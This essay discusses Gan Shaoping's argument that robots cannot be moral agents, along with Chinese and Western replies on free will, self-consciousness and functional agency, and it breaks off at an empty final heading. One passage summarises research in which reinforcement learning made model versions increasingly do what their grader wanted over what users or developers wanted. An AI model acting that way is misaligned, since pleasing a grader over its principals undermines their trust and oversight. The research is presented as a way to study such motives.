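# Gan Shaoping on whether machines can be moral agents

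## Who Gan Shaoping is and what he was asking

Gan Shaoping (甘绍平) is a Chinese moral philosopher who denies that robots and other AI systems can be moral agents. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, have duties and be held responsible for what it does. Western philosophers and engineers have discussed "artificial moral agents", machines that count as moral agents in some sense, since about 2000. The subject drew wide attention in China in the late 2010s. Much of the dispute is about whether a machine could have free will, self-consciousness and the ability to reason morally. Gan was already an established writer on human rights and applied ethics when he took up the subject, and he had a settled view of what morality is for.

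Gan Shaoping comes from Changsha in Hunan province and took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Munich, according to his Guizhou University staff profile, *Shaoping GAN* (2025). He later directed the ethics section of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a national research academy in Beijing, and served as a vice president of the Chinese Ethics Society. In 2025 he moved to Guizhou University, in south-west China, as a distinguished professor. The profile gives a total of more than 150 papers and lists eight books, two of them in German. *Ethics of Human Rights*, *Ethics of Liberty* and *Research on Frontier Issues in Applied Ethics* are closest to the question of machines, though none of the eight titles mentions machines.

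### A method for moral disputes

In *应用伦理学在民主时代的功能* ("Functions of Applied Ethics in Democratic Times"), Gan says the job of applied ethics is to answer moral problems that were unknown to traditional philosophy and that existing law cannot handle. The problems robots raise fit that description well. His proposal for answering such problems is called "procedural-consensus theory", and he states it most fully in *应用伦理学的论证问题* ("Problems of Proof in Applied Ethics"), an essay from 2004 or later.

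The essay starts from the fact that every school of ethics claims to be valid for everyone, yet the schools disagree. Gan goes through utilitarianism, contract theory, the ethics of care, Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility and Kant, and finds each of them one-sided. He thinks they share a "moral viewpoint" on which every individual human being counts, and he identifies this with the principle of human rights. That principle is not open to a vote, and it yields a rough ranking in which, for instance, a person's life comes before public property, and human interests come before those of the environment and other species. The ranking doesn't settle every conflict. Gan's examples are abortion and therapeutic cloning, where both sides can say that they respect human rights. In such cases, an ethics committee should debate the matter and, if it still cannot agree, decide by majority. Since majorities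 make mistakes, the people affected must be able to reopen the decision by appealing, for example to a constitutional court, or by protesting in public. The aim is an answer that most people can accept morally, which Gan distinguishes from moral truth.

"Consensus" is a slightly misleading label for this view, because it also relies heavily on human rights, which are in place before any procedure begins. Gan keeps both elements in an interview, *探寻作为自足学科体系的应用伦理学* ("Applied Ethics as a Self-Contained Discipline"; Gan and Jiao 2024). He again says the goal is consensus suited to the situation, and he maintains that there is a universal morality all human beings can accept. His method there is "reflective equilibrium", the American philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and particular judgements to one another until they fit.

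### The 2017 article and what came after

Gan's known text on machines is 机器人怎么可能拥有权利 ("How could robots possibly have rights"), published in the third issue of 伦理学研究 (*Ethical Research*) in 2017. The title is a rhetorical question, and a strong one, because "could possibly" covers future robots as well as those of 2017.

The best available account of the argument in Gan's article comes from an opponent, Yang Tongjin, an environmental ethicist at Guangxi University who thinks robots can become moral agents. Yang cites the article in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern"; Yang 2020). As he reports the position, a robot that follows human moral principles is still not a moral agent, because it does not understand what the principles mean and does not act on them, but only runs software that people programmed in advance. Yang attributes this position jointly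 to Gan and to a 2019 article by Lei Ruipeng and Feng Junyan on whether robots are moral agents. The wording is therefore Yang's, and the emphasis may come as much from Lei and Feng as from Gan.

It is unclear what prompted Gan to write the article. Two public events happened around the same time, but nothing known ties the article to either. In 2016, a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". In July 2017, China's State Council published its plan for a new generation of AI, which called for ethical norms alongside the technology. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"), dates the surge of Chinese work on AI ethics from that plan. The survey covers July 2017 to January 2021 and does not discuss Gan.

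No later article, lecture or interview by Gan on AI, up to 2026, has been found. Because he publishes so much, this is only weak evidence that he has said nothing more about it. His two traceable publications from 2024 are on other subjects. One is the interview on applied ethics, whose abstract does not mention AI. The other, *现代伦理学中利他主义的地位* ("The Status of Altruism in Modern Ethics"; Gan, 2024), argues that in a large society of strangers, goodwill cannot depend on feeling or one-sided sacrifice. Instead, it argues, goodwill has to work through institutions, with sanctions for bad conduct and incentives for good conduct.

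The altruism article bears indirectly on whether robots can be moral agents. If decent conduct among strangers depends more on well-designed institutions than on anyone's motives, a machine's lack of motives seems less of an obstacle. But incentives and sanctions work on beings that want something and have something to lose, and it is doubtful that a robot does.

### Agents and patients

Yang's paper also draws a distinction that the whole debate needs, between moral agents and moral patients. Following the American philosopher Paul Taylor, Yang breaks moral agency down into several abilities. An agent can tell right from wrong, weigh the moral reasons for and against its possible actions, decide on the strength of those reasons, and summon the will to carry out the decision. It can also answer to others if it fails to do so. A moral patient is a being to which agents owe consideration because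 their actions can make its life go better or worse. It need not have any of an agent's abilities.

An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. If she promises to look after a neighbour's child and then forgets, the neighbour can reasonably ask her to explain herself, and she also has a claim not to be lied to or hurt. An infant is only a patient. Nobody thinks a baby does wrong by knocking hot tea over someone, but an adult who scalds the baby on purpose wrongs it. Older children are in between, and people hold them partly responsible. On the usual view in animal ethics, a dog is also only a patient. A person who kicks a dog for fun breaks a duty, but a dog that bites someone does not, even though its owner may train it or shut it in afterwards.

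The dog is the more disputed case. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people cruel to one another and damages the humanity of the person who does it. On his account, an owner who shoots a faithful old dog once it is no longer useful acts inhumanely, but the duty he breaches is not owed to the dog. Yang applies the same reasoning to robots, arguing that people who enjoy abusing lifelike machines are practising abuse. This is a reason to restrain them even if the machine feels nothing, but it leaves open whether the machine itself has any moral claim.

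Yang concludes that being an agent is enough to earn moral consideration but is not necessary for it. An argument that robots are not agents therefore does not show, on its own, that people owe them nothing.

### One English term, several Chinese ones

Chinese has no single fixed equivalent for "moral agent", and one of the common translations has several other uses.

| Chinese term | Literal sense | What authors use it for |
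|---|---|---|
| 道德行为体 | moral acting entity | moral agent |
| 道德行为者, 道德行动者 | moral doer | moral agent |
| 道德代理人 | moral representative | moral agent, in older environmental ethics |
| 道德主体 | moral subject | moral agent, moral patient, or both |
| 道德承受体 | moral receiving entity | moral patient |

Yang once translated "moral agent" as 道德代理人, a word for someone who acts on another's behalf, and "moral patient" as 道德顾客, "moral customer". The choice made some sense in environmental ethics, where only humans can think morally and so speak for the rest of nature and serve its interests. Another scholar, Yao Xiaona, questioned the translation of "agent" in 2010. For discussions of robots, where the machine might be the agent, Yang switched to 道德行为体, which he describes as the usual choice.

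The term 道德主体 is harder to interpret. Hou notes that it is a standard translation of "moral agent" and names two authors who use it this way. The Chinese edition of Taylor's book uses it to translate Taylor's "moral subject", which means a moral patient. Yang uses it to cover both agents and patients. A reader could therefore take the sentence "robots are not 道德主体" to deny that robots act morally, that anyone can wrong them, or both.

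The word 主体 also has a philosophical meaning, since it is the ordinary term for a subject as opposed to an object. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体* ("Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject") argues from Marx that moral subjecthood is rooted in the human activity of remaking the world through material production. An AI system, as a tool, does not meet that standard. An author who asks only whether a machine can be an "acting entity" is applying a much lower one, so two such authors can give opposite answers while agreeing on all the facts about machines. Yang reports Gan's view in Yang's own vocabulary, so his summary does not settle which term Gan preferred.

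### Three questions, and why the title asks about rights

Three questions entered the literature at different times: whether a machine can act morally, whether anyone can wrong it, and whether the law should treat it as a person. Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), recounts that philosophers first asked whether people could hold robots responsible, and only later whether robots deserved consideration or rights. Some authors take the questions together, as Sun (2024) does in *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots*.

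In familiar cases, the answers can easily differ. An infant cannot act morally, but others can wrong it, and the law counts it as a person who can inherit a house. Others can also wrong a dog, though Kant disagreed, but most legal systems treat it as property. A company owns assets and appears in court under its own name, though nobody thinks it feels pain. The European idea of "electronic persons" would give robots a legal status like a company's. Their obligations would include making good the damage they cause, and a legislature could adopt such a rule without believing anything about a robot's inner life.

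Chinese authors have also treated the questions separately. Dai Yibin, whose 2020 article Hou summarises, agrees with Gan that robots cannot be moral agents, arguing that they have no mental states. But Dai thinks robots could become moral patients if they have learned language and can engage with people, like a care robot looking after an old person, or if people have formed a meaningful bond with them.

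Gan's title concerns rights, which have to do with being wronged or with legal standing, but the argument that Yang reports concerns agency. Gan's earlier work, which relies on the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, suggests how he may have got from one to the other. Gewirth argues that if I want to act at all, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being: life, an intact body, food and shelter. I must therefore hold that I have a right to these things and that others may not take them from me. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so to be consistent I must respect their freedom and well-being as I want them to respect mine. On this account, rights come from agency. If Gan still thought so in 2017, showing that a robot has no will of its own would also show that it has no basis for claiming rights.

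Infants are a problem for this argument because they cannot reason from a need to a right, yet Gan plainly wants them to have rights. He faults contract theory for failing people who lack rational judgement, and praises Gewirth's principle because it also covers people who cannot take part in any agreement. In *Contract Theory and Human Dignity*, a short reply to the German philosopher Friedo Ricken, Gan calls human dignity absolute and unconditional, and says that we owe people respect even when they do nothing to further our interests. So on his own view, a human being can have rights without being an agent.

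Something other than a lack of agency must therefore exclude robots. It might simply be that they are not human, in which case their lack of free will or understanding hardly matters. Or it might be that they cannot feel. Gan's essay on proof credits utilitarianism with seeing that only individual living beings experience happiness and pain, so states and cultures have no moral standing of their own. A robot that feels nothing would fail the same test. But the test is for moral patients, so a machine that could suffer would pass it however little it understood of morality.

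## Free will, self-consciousness and moral reasoning

Gan's case against machines as moral agents has three steps:

1. A moral agent must have free will, be conscious of itself as the one who acts, and be able to reason morally, which means weighing moral reasons and acting because of them.
2. Robots lack these capacities. They do not understand moral principles and only run software that people wrote in advance.
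3. So robots are not moral agents.

The argument's conclusion and the remark about software come from Yang's joint summary of Gan, Lei and Feng, which does not mention free will or self-consciousness. The steps about free will and self-consciousness are reconstructed from Gan's earlier use of Gewirth, whose argument works only for a being that acts voluntarily, for purposes it recognises as its own.

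Duan Weiwen, another Chinese philosopher, listed similar capacities in a 2017 paper, published the same year as Gan's article. According to Hou's summary, Duan called AI a "quasi-subject" because it only imitates what a subject does, without having a will, self-consciousness or free will.

If an agent needs all these capacities, Gan only has to show that robots lack one of them. His opponents can reply that robots could have them all, or that agency requires less, as defenders of functional accounts argue.

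### Not yet, or never

The claim that robots lack free will might be about today's machines or all possible ones. Gan's title suggests the broader claim, but the reason Yang reports supports only the narrower one. If a robot runs software written in advance, that is because engineers built it that way, and they might build the next one differently. To show that robots can never have free will, Gan needs a further premise about what no machine can be.

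Ye Liangfang (2019), a law professor at Zhejiang University, noticed the same gap in the debate over criminal liability for AI. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), Ye criticises opponents of liability who say only that the technology is not advanced enough. Ye calls this "wavering" denial, since it concedes that a more advanced AI could be liable, and defends "thorough" denial instead.

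Ye thinks consciousness can neither arise in a machine by itself nor enter it from outside. Human consciousness develops through growing up, which machines do not do. Even if scientists worked out how brains produce consciousness, Ye says, they could not build it into something non-living. Ye also argues that machines lack free will because people control them. A driverless car does not move until someone starts it, and anyone who believes that people will always be able to switch a machine off is accepting that it has no free will.

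The argument from control is weak. Guards can lock someone up and doctors can anaesthetise a patient, but neither shows that the person had no free will beforehand. The point about childhood is better, but it shows only that machines could not become conscious in the way humans do. Ye needs this to be the only way, but doesn't establish that it is. Ye's claim that AI could excel only in single domains, such as Go, is also out of date now that there are general-purpose language models.

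Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, at Xiamen University, are more open to the idea of conscious machines. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"), they rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, and on multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can play the same role. If pain is the state that damage causes and that makes a creature pull away and avoid the source in future, then pain doesn't by definition require living tissue. Many philosophers reject functionalism, but anyone who claims that machines can never be conscious has to give a reason for rejecting it.

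### From agency to rights

Gan's title is about rights, and infants have rights without being agents. So even if no machine could ever be an agent, machines might still have rights. Gan could reply that infants will grow into agents, but some people with severe disabilities never will, and he would not want to deny them rights. The reply might also support rights for some machines, because if future agency counts, an early version of a system that its developers will later turn into an agent would have a claim too.

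The American philosopher David Gunkel, whom Yang discusses, separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should. One familiar position infers "should not" from "cannot". Robots can't understand or enjoy rights, so it makes no sense to say they should have them. Gan's title suggests something similar. Gunkel finds this position understandable but short-sighted. The position also depends on what "cannot" means. An infant who inherits a house can't understand her right to it, but she still has that right, and her guardians look after it for her.

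Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reach Gan's conclusion for different reasons. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and on theories of the mind that reject Descartes's separation of mind and body. This type of argument covers infants more easily, since they have living bodies and experiences from the start. It may be a safer basis for Gan's view of rights than the argument from agency. However, it would seem to make dogs eligible for rights too, and Gan's ethics starts from human rights.

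### Free will

What a machine would need to have free will depends on what free will is. Yao Dazhi (2016), in *道德责任是如何可能的* ("How Is Moral Responsibility Possible"), starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they do freely. The threat to this freedom is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. Incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe people do act freely, so they must hold that earlier causes do not fix every choice. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier causes fix it, as long as those causes are the right sort, such as the person's own values and deliberation.

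Nahmias (2005), reviewing the collection *Freedom and Determinism*, credits Peter van Inwagen with reviving incompatibilism and Harry Frankfurt with supplying compatibilists with arguments. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, what a woman does today follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before she was born. Neither is up to her, so her action isn't either.

Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Suppose a man decides to shoot someone. Unknown to him, a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had hesitated. He shoots without hesitating, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems fully responsible.

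If free will requires choices that earlier causes do not fix, a computer that always gives the same output for the same input does not have it. Adding chance would not give it free will either. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so they can answer the same question differently, but few people would say this makes them free. Libertarians face a similar problem with humans, because they have to explain how an undetermined choice is under someone's control and not just luck. Yao also finds difficulties in the libertarian position.

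To persuade a compatibilist, Gan would have to show that a robot's conduct has the wrong sort of causes. Pointing out that people made the robot and its software is not enough, because genes, parents and schools also make people what they are. It is unclear which account of free will Gan holds. The title of his *Ethics of Liberty* doesn't settle this, since a prisoner who has lost her liberty may still have a will as free as anyone's.

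In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson tried to avoid the dispute by looking at how people treat one another. He focused on what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment of ill will and gratitude for kindness. If a stranger treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way.

With small children and people with severe mental illness, adults often suspend these attitudes and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson called this the objective attitude. He thought holding people responsible was so much a part of human relationships that a theory about determinism could not give anyone a good reason to stop. People mostly take the objective attitude toward robots today. If a delivery robot runs over a woman's foot, she may swear at it, but she complains to the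 company.

In *人工智能体有自由意志吗* ("Do Artificial Agents Have Free Will?"), Nan Xing (2021), a philosopher at Peking University, uses the theory of reactive attitudes, such as resentment, to develop a concept of "practical freedom". Nan thinks artificial agents can meet two important conditions for it, since their behaviour can be unpredictable and their goals can conflict. But Nan sees them having very serious difficulty with a third condition, a shared acceptance of expectations and demands, which Nan considers crucial.

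Acceptance matters so much because it helps give people good reason to resent a broken promise. The weather is unpredictable, and a heating system that has to save energy as well as keep a house warm has conflicting goals, but nobody has good reason to resent either. If a flatmate promises to pay her share of the rent and then spends the money on a holiday, the others resent it because she knew they were relying on her and had accepted that they were entitled to. She can apologise and make amends, and she can complain in turn if they break a promise to her.

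A language model can produce an apology, often a good one. But it may make the same mistake in the next conversation, and it rarely holds its users to anything, so it is doubtful that it has accepted a demand in the flatmate's sense. The difficulty Nan described before such models came into wide use therefore remains, but it does not show that a machine's accepting a demand is impossible. Nan's argument helps Gan's case about present machines and leaves the question open for future ones.

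### Self-consciousness

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the subject of one's thoughts and actions. It differs from phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences at all, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A newborn presumably feels pain long before she can think of it as hers. Critics of artificial moral agents appeal to both, but an argument about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

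In a 2021 article that Hou summarises, Liu Yong'an treats phenomenal consciousness as the decisive condition for moral agency. Liu argues that AI is not a living organism and so lacks the physical basis for experience. Its apparently conscious behaviour is merely functional and observable only from the outside. It has no first-person point of view from which to reflect on itself, and it lacks empathy and emotion, which Liu considers essential to moral awareness. Liu concludes that AI is not *yet* a moral agent. But future computers may not be living organisms either, so the argument from biology, if it works at all, comes closer to showing that AI can never be one.

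Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui wrote their 2019 paper for a debate on whether the old Confucian distinction between humans and beasts is useful for thinking about robots. According to Hou, they argue that robots have no free will because they have no self-consciousness. They also hold that morality rests on the autonomy of a free will, and conclude that robots cannot develop moral awareness.

The step from self-consciousness to free will is plausible. A man who is about to send an angry email can stop and ask himself whether he should, but only if he notices that he is angry. This requires him to keep track of his own states and act on what he finds. Whether it also requires experience is less clear, so a machine could perhaps meet Dai and Zuo's condition and still fail Liu's.

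In *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents"), Tian Haiping (2025), at Beijing Normal University, argues that real self-reflection brings unease or worry. Tian thinks machines cannot cross this barrier because such unease is beyond "machine intentionality", the way a machine's states are about things.

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can keep track of their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A model trained on human writing can talk fluently about an inner life without having one, but it could not have learned the right answer to this question from its training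 text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

Cameron Berg and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) that prompts directing a model's attention to its own processing made it far more likely to report having experiences. In one model, the researchers also turned down internal features associated with deception and role-play, and such reports became more common. Turning the features up made the reports rarer. This might mean that the model's usual denials of experience are a kind of role-play, or that these features affect many sorts of statement, true and false.

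Lindsey's experiment is more useful for Gan's argument because it shows that a model's report about itself can depend on what is happening inside the model. This self-monitoring is limited and unreliable, but it counts against the view that machines only imitate human talk about the self. It doesn't show that the model experiences anything. Even if a future model scored 100%, Liu could call this just another function observed from outside. People can't observe each other's experiences either, and they infer them partly from having similar bodies and brains. Liu's argument therefore depends on the claim that a mind needs a living body, which functionalists dispute.

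### Training and programming

Many robots in 2017 did run software that people had written in advance, rule by rule. Engineers write the code that trains and runs a language model, but they don't write out what it will say. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. During the first stage of training, it predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, a grader scores the results, and the procedure shifts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely.

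Developers can add written instructions and filters, but the trained network contains no written rule such as "refuse to help with fraud". The refusal comes from the combined effect of the network's numerical weights, and it can extend to frauds that nobody thought of during training.

This defeats the claim that such a machine only follows a prewritten list of rules, but not the more important claim that machines do not understand moral principles or act on them. Training rewards conduct, so a model that refuses to help with fraud because fraud hurts people can score the same as one that refuses because refusals score well. Children also learn morality partly through praise and punishment, so a history of rewards does not by itself show whether a model understands moral principles. What the model has learned from those rewards matters more, and two studies from 2026 are relevant to this.

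In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in fictional ones to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test scores but not its results on separate audits.

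Gan could cite the direct training as an example of a machine only learning to fit a pattern. The effect of the advice training is harder for him to explain. A person who learns to give good advice about lying and then lies less has probably grasped something general about why lying is wrong. Still, the training may only have strengthened the machine's habit of talking and acting like a decent character, without any weighing of reasons.

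In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to separate the possible motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

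Reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing whoever grades it, which is close to what a sceptic like Gan would suspect. Because safety training was missing, it is risky to generalise to models that people use. But the method is valuable because it lets researchers test why a model behaves well when they couldn't tell from its behaviour alone.

### A refused fraud

Suppose someone asks a model to write a fake bank email that tricks pensioners into giving up their passwords. The model refuses, explains that the pensioners would lose their savings because they trusted a lie, and offers to write a warning about such emails instead. A person who gave this answer would deserve some credit. What more would Gan need to see before giving the model the same credit?

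He would need evidence that the reason explains the refusal. A researcher could look for it by varying the request. If the bank wants the email for a security exercise and its staff have agreed to take part, no pensioner will lose anything, and the model should help. If a fraudster asks for "a friendly reminder to confirm your login details" and his purpose comes out later in the conversation, the model should stop helping, even though the request contains no suspicious words. The researcher could also borrow from Højmark and colleagues and teach the model that its grader rewards help of every kind. If the model still refused to help with the fraud but helped with the exercise, that would be good evidence that it was acting on the reason it gave.

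Gan might still deny that the model understands the principle. The model has done well if understanding means being able to explain a principle, apply it to new cases and recognise exceptions. But if it means having certain experiences, no answer about fraud could show that the model understands.

Gan's use of Gewirth suggests another requirement. Gewirth's agent respects the pensioners' well-being because she needs well-being herself. The model can reproduce this argument, but it has no savings to lose, and it is unclear what need of its own the argument could start from. To meet the requirement, a machine would need purposes that others could frustrate, and it would have to see its own need for freedom as a reason to respect theirs. It would then also have the beginnings of a claim to rights.

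## The case for artificial moral agents in China and the West

Most of Gan's requirements for moral agency concern what goes on inside the agent. Many defenders of artificial moral agents start from conduct instead. On a functional account, something is a moral agent because of what it does, and it doesn't need inner experience. Defenders of such accounts differ a lot in how strict their criteria are and in what they think follows once a machine meets them.

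### Agency without a mind

Two Oxford researchers, Floridi and Sanders (2004), give the best-known undemanding account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An insulin pump that gives a larger dose when a patient's blood sugar rises is interactive, because it changes its state in response to a stimulus. If it also changes state without a stimulus, it is autonomous. If it can revise its own rule for matching doses to readings, it is adaptable.

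A threshold then determines whether the pump is morally good or evil. If the threshold is a minimum safe blood sugar level, the pump is good as long as every dose keeps blood sugar above that level, and evil if any dose doesn't. This is an odd use of "evil", since nobody would call a nurse evil for one wrong dose.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer attends to. A patient who looks only at readings and doses sees the pump change its rule, so the pump can be adaptable at that level. It is not adaptable at the level of an engineer who sees the whole program, because the program is fixed and includes the instructions for revising the doses.

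This weakens the objection that robots only run software people wrote in advance. The objection relies on describing the robot at the engineer's level. At a low enough level, an observer of a human being would also see only a body's mechanical operations and no agency. Gan therefore needs a reason to describe people at one level and robots at another. He might answer that each of us knows from our own case that people act for reasons, and that nobody has this sort of knowledge about a pump.

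But Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, and their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can qualify. Gan's conditions are for a being that can answer for what it does. He could accept everything they say about the pump and object only to calling it a "moral agent". The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey (2014) instead calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and thinks this is a sound alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents.

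### Sullins's robot nurse

The American philosopher John Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders but asks for more. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets three conditions:

- **Autonomy:** nobody is directly controlling the robot. A remotely operated Mars rover fails this condition.
- **Intentionality:** the robot's behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm.
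- **Responsibility:** people can make sense of what the robot does only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone.

Sullins's example is a robot nurse that works without direct control, acts in a seemingly deliberate way and behaves as if it believed it had a duty to its patients, whether or not it really believes this. Sullins holds that a robot that meets all three conditions has moral rights and responsibilities even if it isn't a person, so his disagreement with Gan goes well beyond terminology.

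Sullins also answers Selmer Bringsjord, a Western philosopher whose view is very close to Gan's. Bringsjord used a robot called PERI, whose program determined whether it held a globe, which stood for doing something good, or dropped it, which stood for doing something bad. He argued that adding a random factor might surprise the programmers but would not make the choice PERI's own. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so this standard might rule out humans as well. On this view, robust free will is a "red herring".

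The reply works against the demand for free will, but Sullins's other conditions have a weakness. People often have to talk about a machine's beliefs and goals because they can't predict its behavior any other way. This is already true of language models, since nobody can work out what one will write by inspecting its weights. A model answering patients' calls on a hospital ward at night might well seem to accept a duty to them. Gan could say that this shows only how people explain the model, and that it is still an open question whether the model has accepted anything.

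### Moor's four kinds

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, tried to sort out what people mean when they call a robot ethical. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished these:

| Kind | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences | A digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built in | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
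| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information, make judgements and resolve conflicts between principles | A future disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

Gan requires free will and self-consciousness, which would make a machine a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, though Moor asks for consciousness in general. Gan's demand for moral reasoning is harder to place, because Moor thinks explicit agents could act *from* ethical principles, and not merely in accordance with them, without being conscious. According to Yang, Gan denies that robots act on moral principles at all, so he apparently doubts that a machine could be even an explicit agent in Moor's sense.

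Moor supports the possibility with an analogy to chess. A chess program has no consciousness or free will, yet it plays well because it has the right information and processes it well. Moor suggests that ethical decisions could work the same way. One objection is that a good chess move is good whatever led to it, while people care why someone did a kind thing. If a woman visits her sick uncle every week only because she wants his money, the rest of the family will think less of her when they find out. This shows that reasons matter in ethics in a way they don't in chess, but not that only a conscious being can have them.

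Moor's own claims are fairly modest, and Gan could accept most of them. Moor leaves open whether robots could become full ethical agents, but thought it unlikely in the foreseeable future. In his view, robots that are only explicit agents would have no rights, and people could repair or reprogram them if they went wrong.

### Building machines that behave well

A separate project is to make machines behave decently when no one is watching them. Its best-known statement is the book *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The Chinese philosopher Wang Liang describes two routes in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* ("How Context-Adaptive Moral Decision-Making by AI Is Possible"). On the "top-down" route, engineers choose an ethical theory and write it into the machine. On the "bottom-up" route, the machine learns moral norms from its surroundings. Wang prefers the second because fixed theories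 work poorly in complicated situations. Wang also thinks learning by imitating good people, an idea from virtue ethics, fits well with machine learning.

In 2000, Allen and two co-authors proposed the "Moral Turing Test" as a way of measuring success. Alan Turing had suggested that a machine should count as thinking if people could not tell from conversation that it was a machine. The moral version tests whether a robot's conduct meets human moral standards. Ho Tsung-Hsing, a philosopher in Taiwan, illustrates it in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* ("Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots", 2020) with a household robot that goes to the supermarket. To pass, the robot must not push people out of its way or leave without paying, whether or not it understands why stealing is wrong.

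Passing such a test would make the robot safer to use, but it wouldn't make it responsible. Gan could want every robot to pass and still deny that any is a moral agent. Supporters sometimes blur this distinction. In a passage that Yang quotes, Allen says the ultimate aim is to build agents that deserve moral praise. A machine would need to be more than reliable to deserve praise for its honesty, because a cash machine that counts correctly doesn't deserve praise. Yang also notes that building morally capable robots is an established goal of the field, and gives this as a reason many scholars think robots can become moral agents. It is a poor reason, because people can pursue an impossible goal for a long time.

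### Yang's four answers

Yang answers Gan in four steps. They come in a part of the paper that argues that robots deserve moral consideration, so their first purpose is to show that robots can be moral patients, and the question of agency comes later. Some of Yang's arguments succeed at the first task but fail at the second.

Yang begins by claiming that modern ethicists mostly judge actions, policies and laws by their consequences, without asking about motives. This is too strong, since Kant still has many followers. Even a strict consequentialist can say that an earthquake that kills thousands is terrible without treating the earthquake as an agent that did something wrong. Gan, in any case, finds utilitarianism one-sided. Yang's focus on consequences does have some force against Gan's later work on altruism, where he relies on institutions more than on goodwill, but institutions still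 need people to run and obey them.

The next step concerns companies, which have no nervous system, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and have motives that are hard to identify. People still judge a company's decisions by whether they fit widely accepted values and whether they help or harm those affected. This is a better argument, because people already treat companies as answerable although they have no minds of their own. But a company's members do have minds. Investigators who want to know whether a manufacturer meant to mislead its customers can read its managers' emails. Gan could say that a company gets its agency from such people and that a robot has nobody to get it from. He would probably also deny that a company run entirely by machines was a moral agent.

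Yang then argues that nobody can observe another's motives directly, so people infer them from conduct. Yang concludes that, for practical purposes, we can treat the outward behaviour of a person or a robot as its motive and judge it by results. The premise is mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A doctor may know about a patient's headache only from what the patient says and does, but the headache is not the same thing as the complaining. Similarly, the woman who visits her uncle in the hope of an inheritance might behave just like a loving niece until she learns what is in his will.

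Yang's claim that motives can be seen only in conduct is also less true of machines than of humans, because researchers can experiment on a model's internal activity and training.

For support, Yang quotes the American philosopher Kenneth Himma, who says that if something walks, talks and acts enough like me, I may have to treat it as if it were a moral agent, even if I can't justifiably believe it has a mind. The words "as if" make this a remark about what I should do when I'm unsure, and it could oblige me to be careful with a robot that isn't a moral agent. Himma is also an awkward source for Yang to cite, because Ho lists him among the philosophers who think a moral agent needs psychological properties such as consciousness.

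Finally, Yang appeals to determinism, arguing that earlier conditions determine human moral choices too, so the gap between people and robots is smaller than it looks. Sullins gives Bringsjord much the same reply. But an apology is normally something a person does for reasons and a sneeze is not, even though both have prior causes. So determinism doesn't answer Gan's objection that robots don't understand moral principles.

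### Imperfect agents

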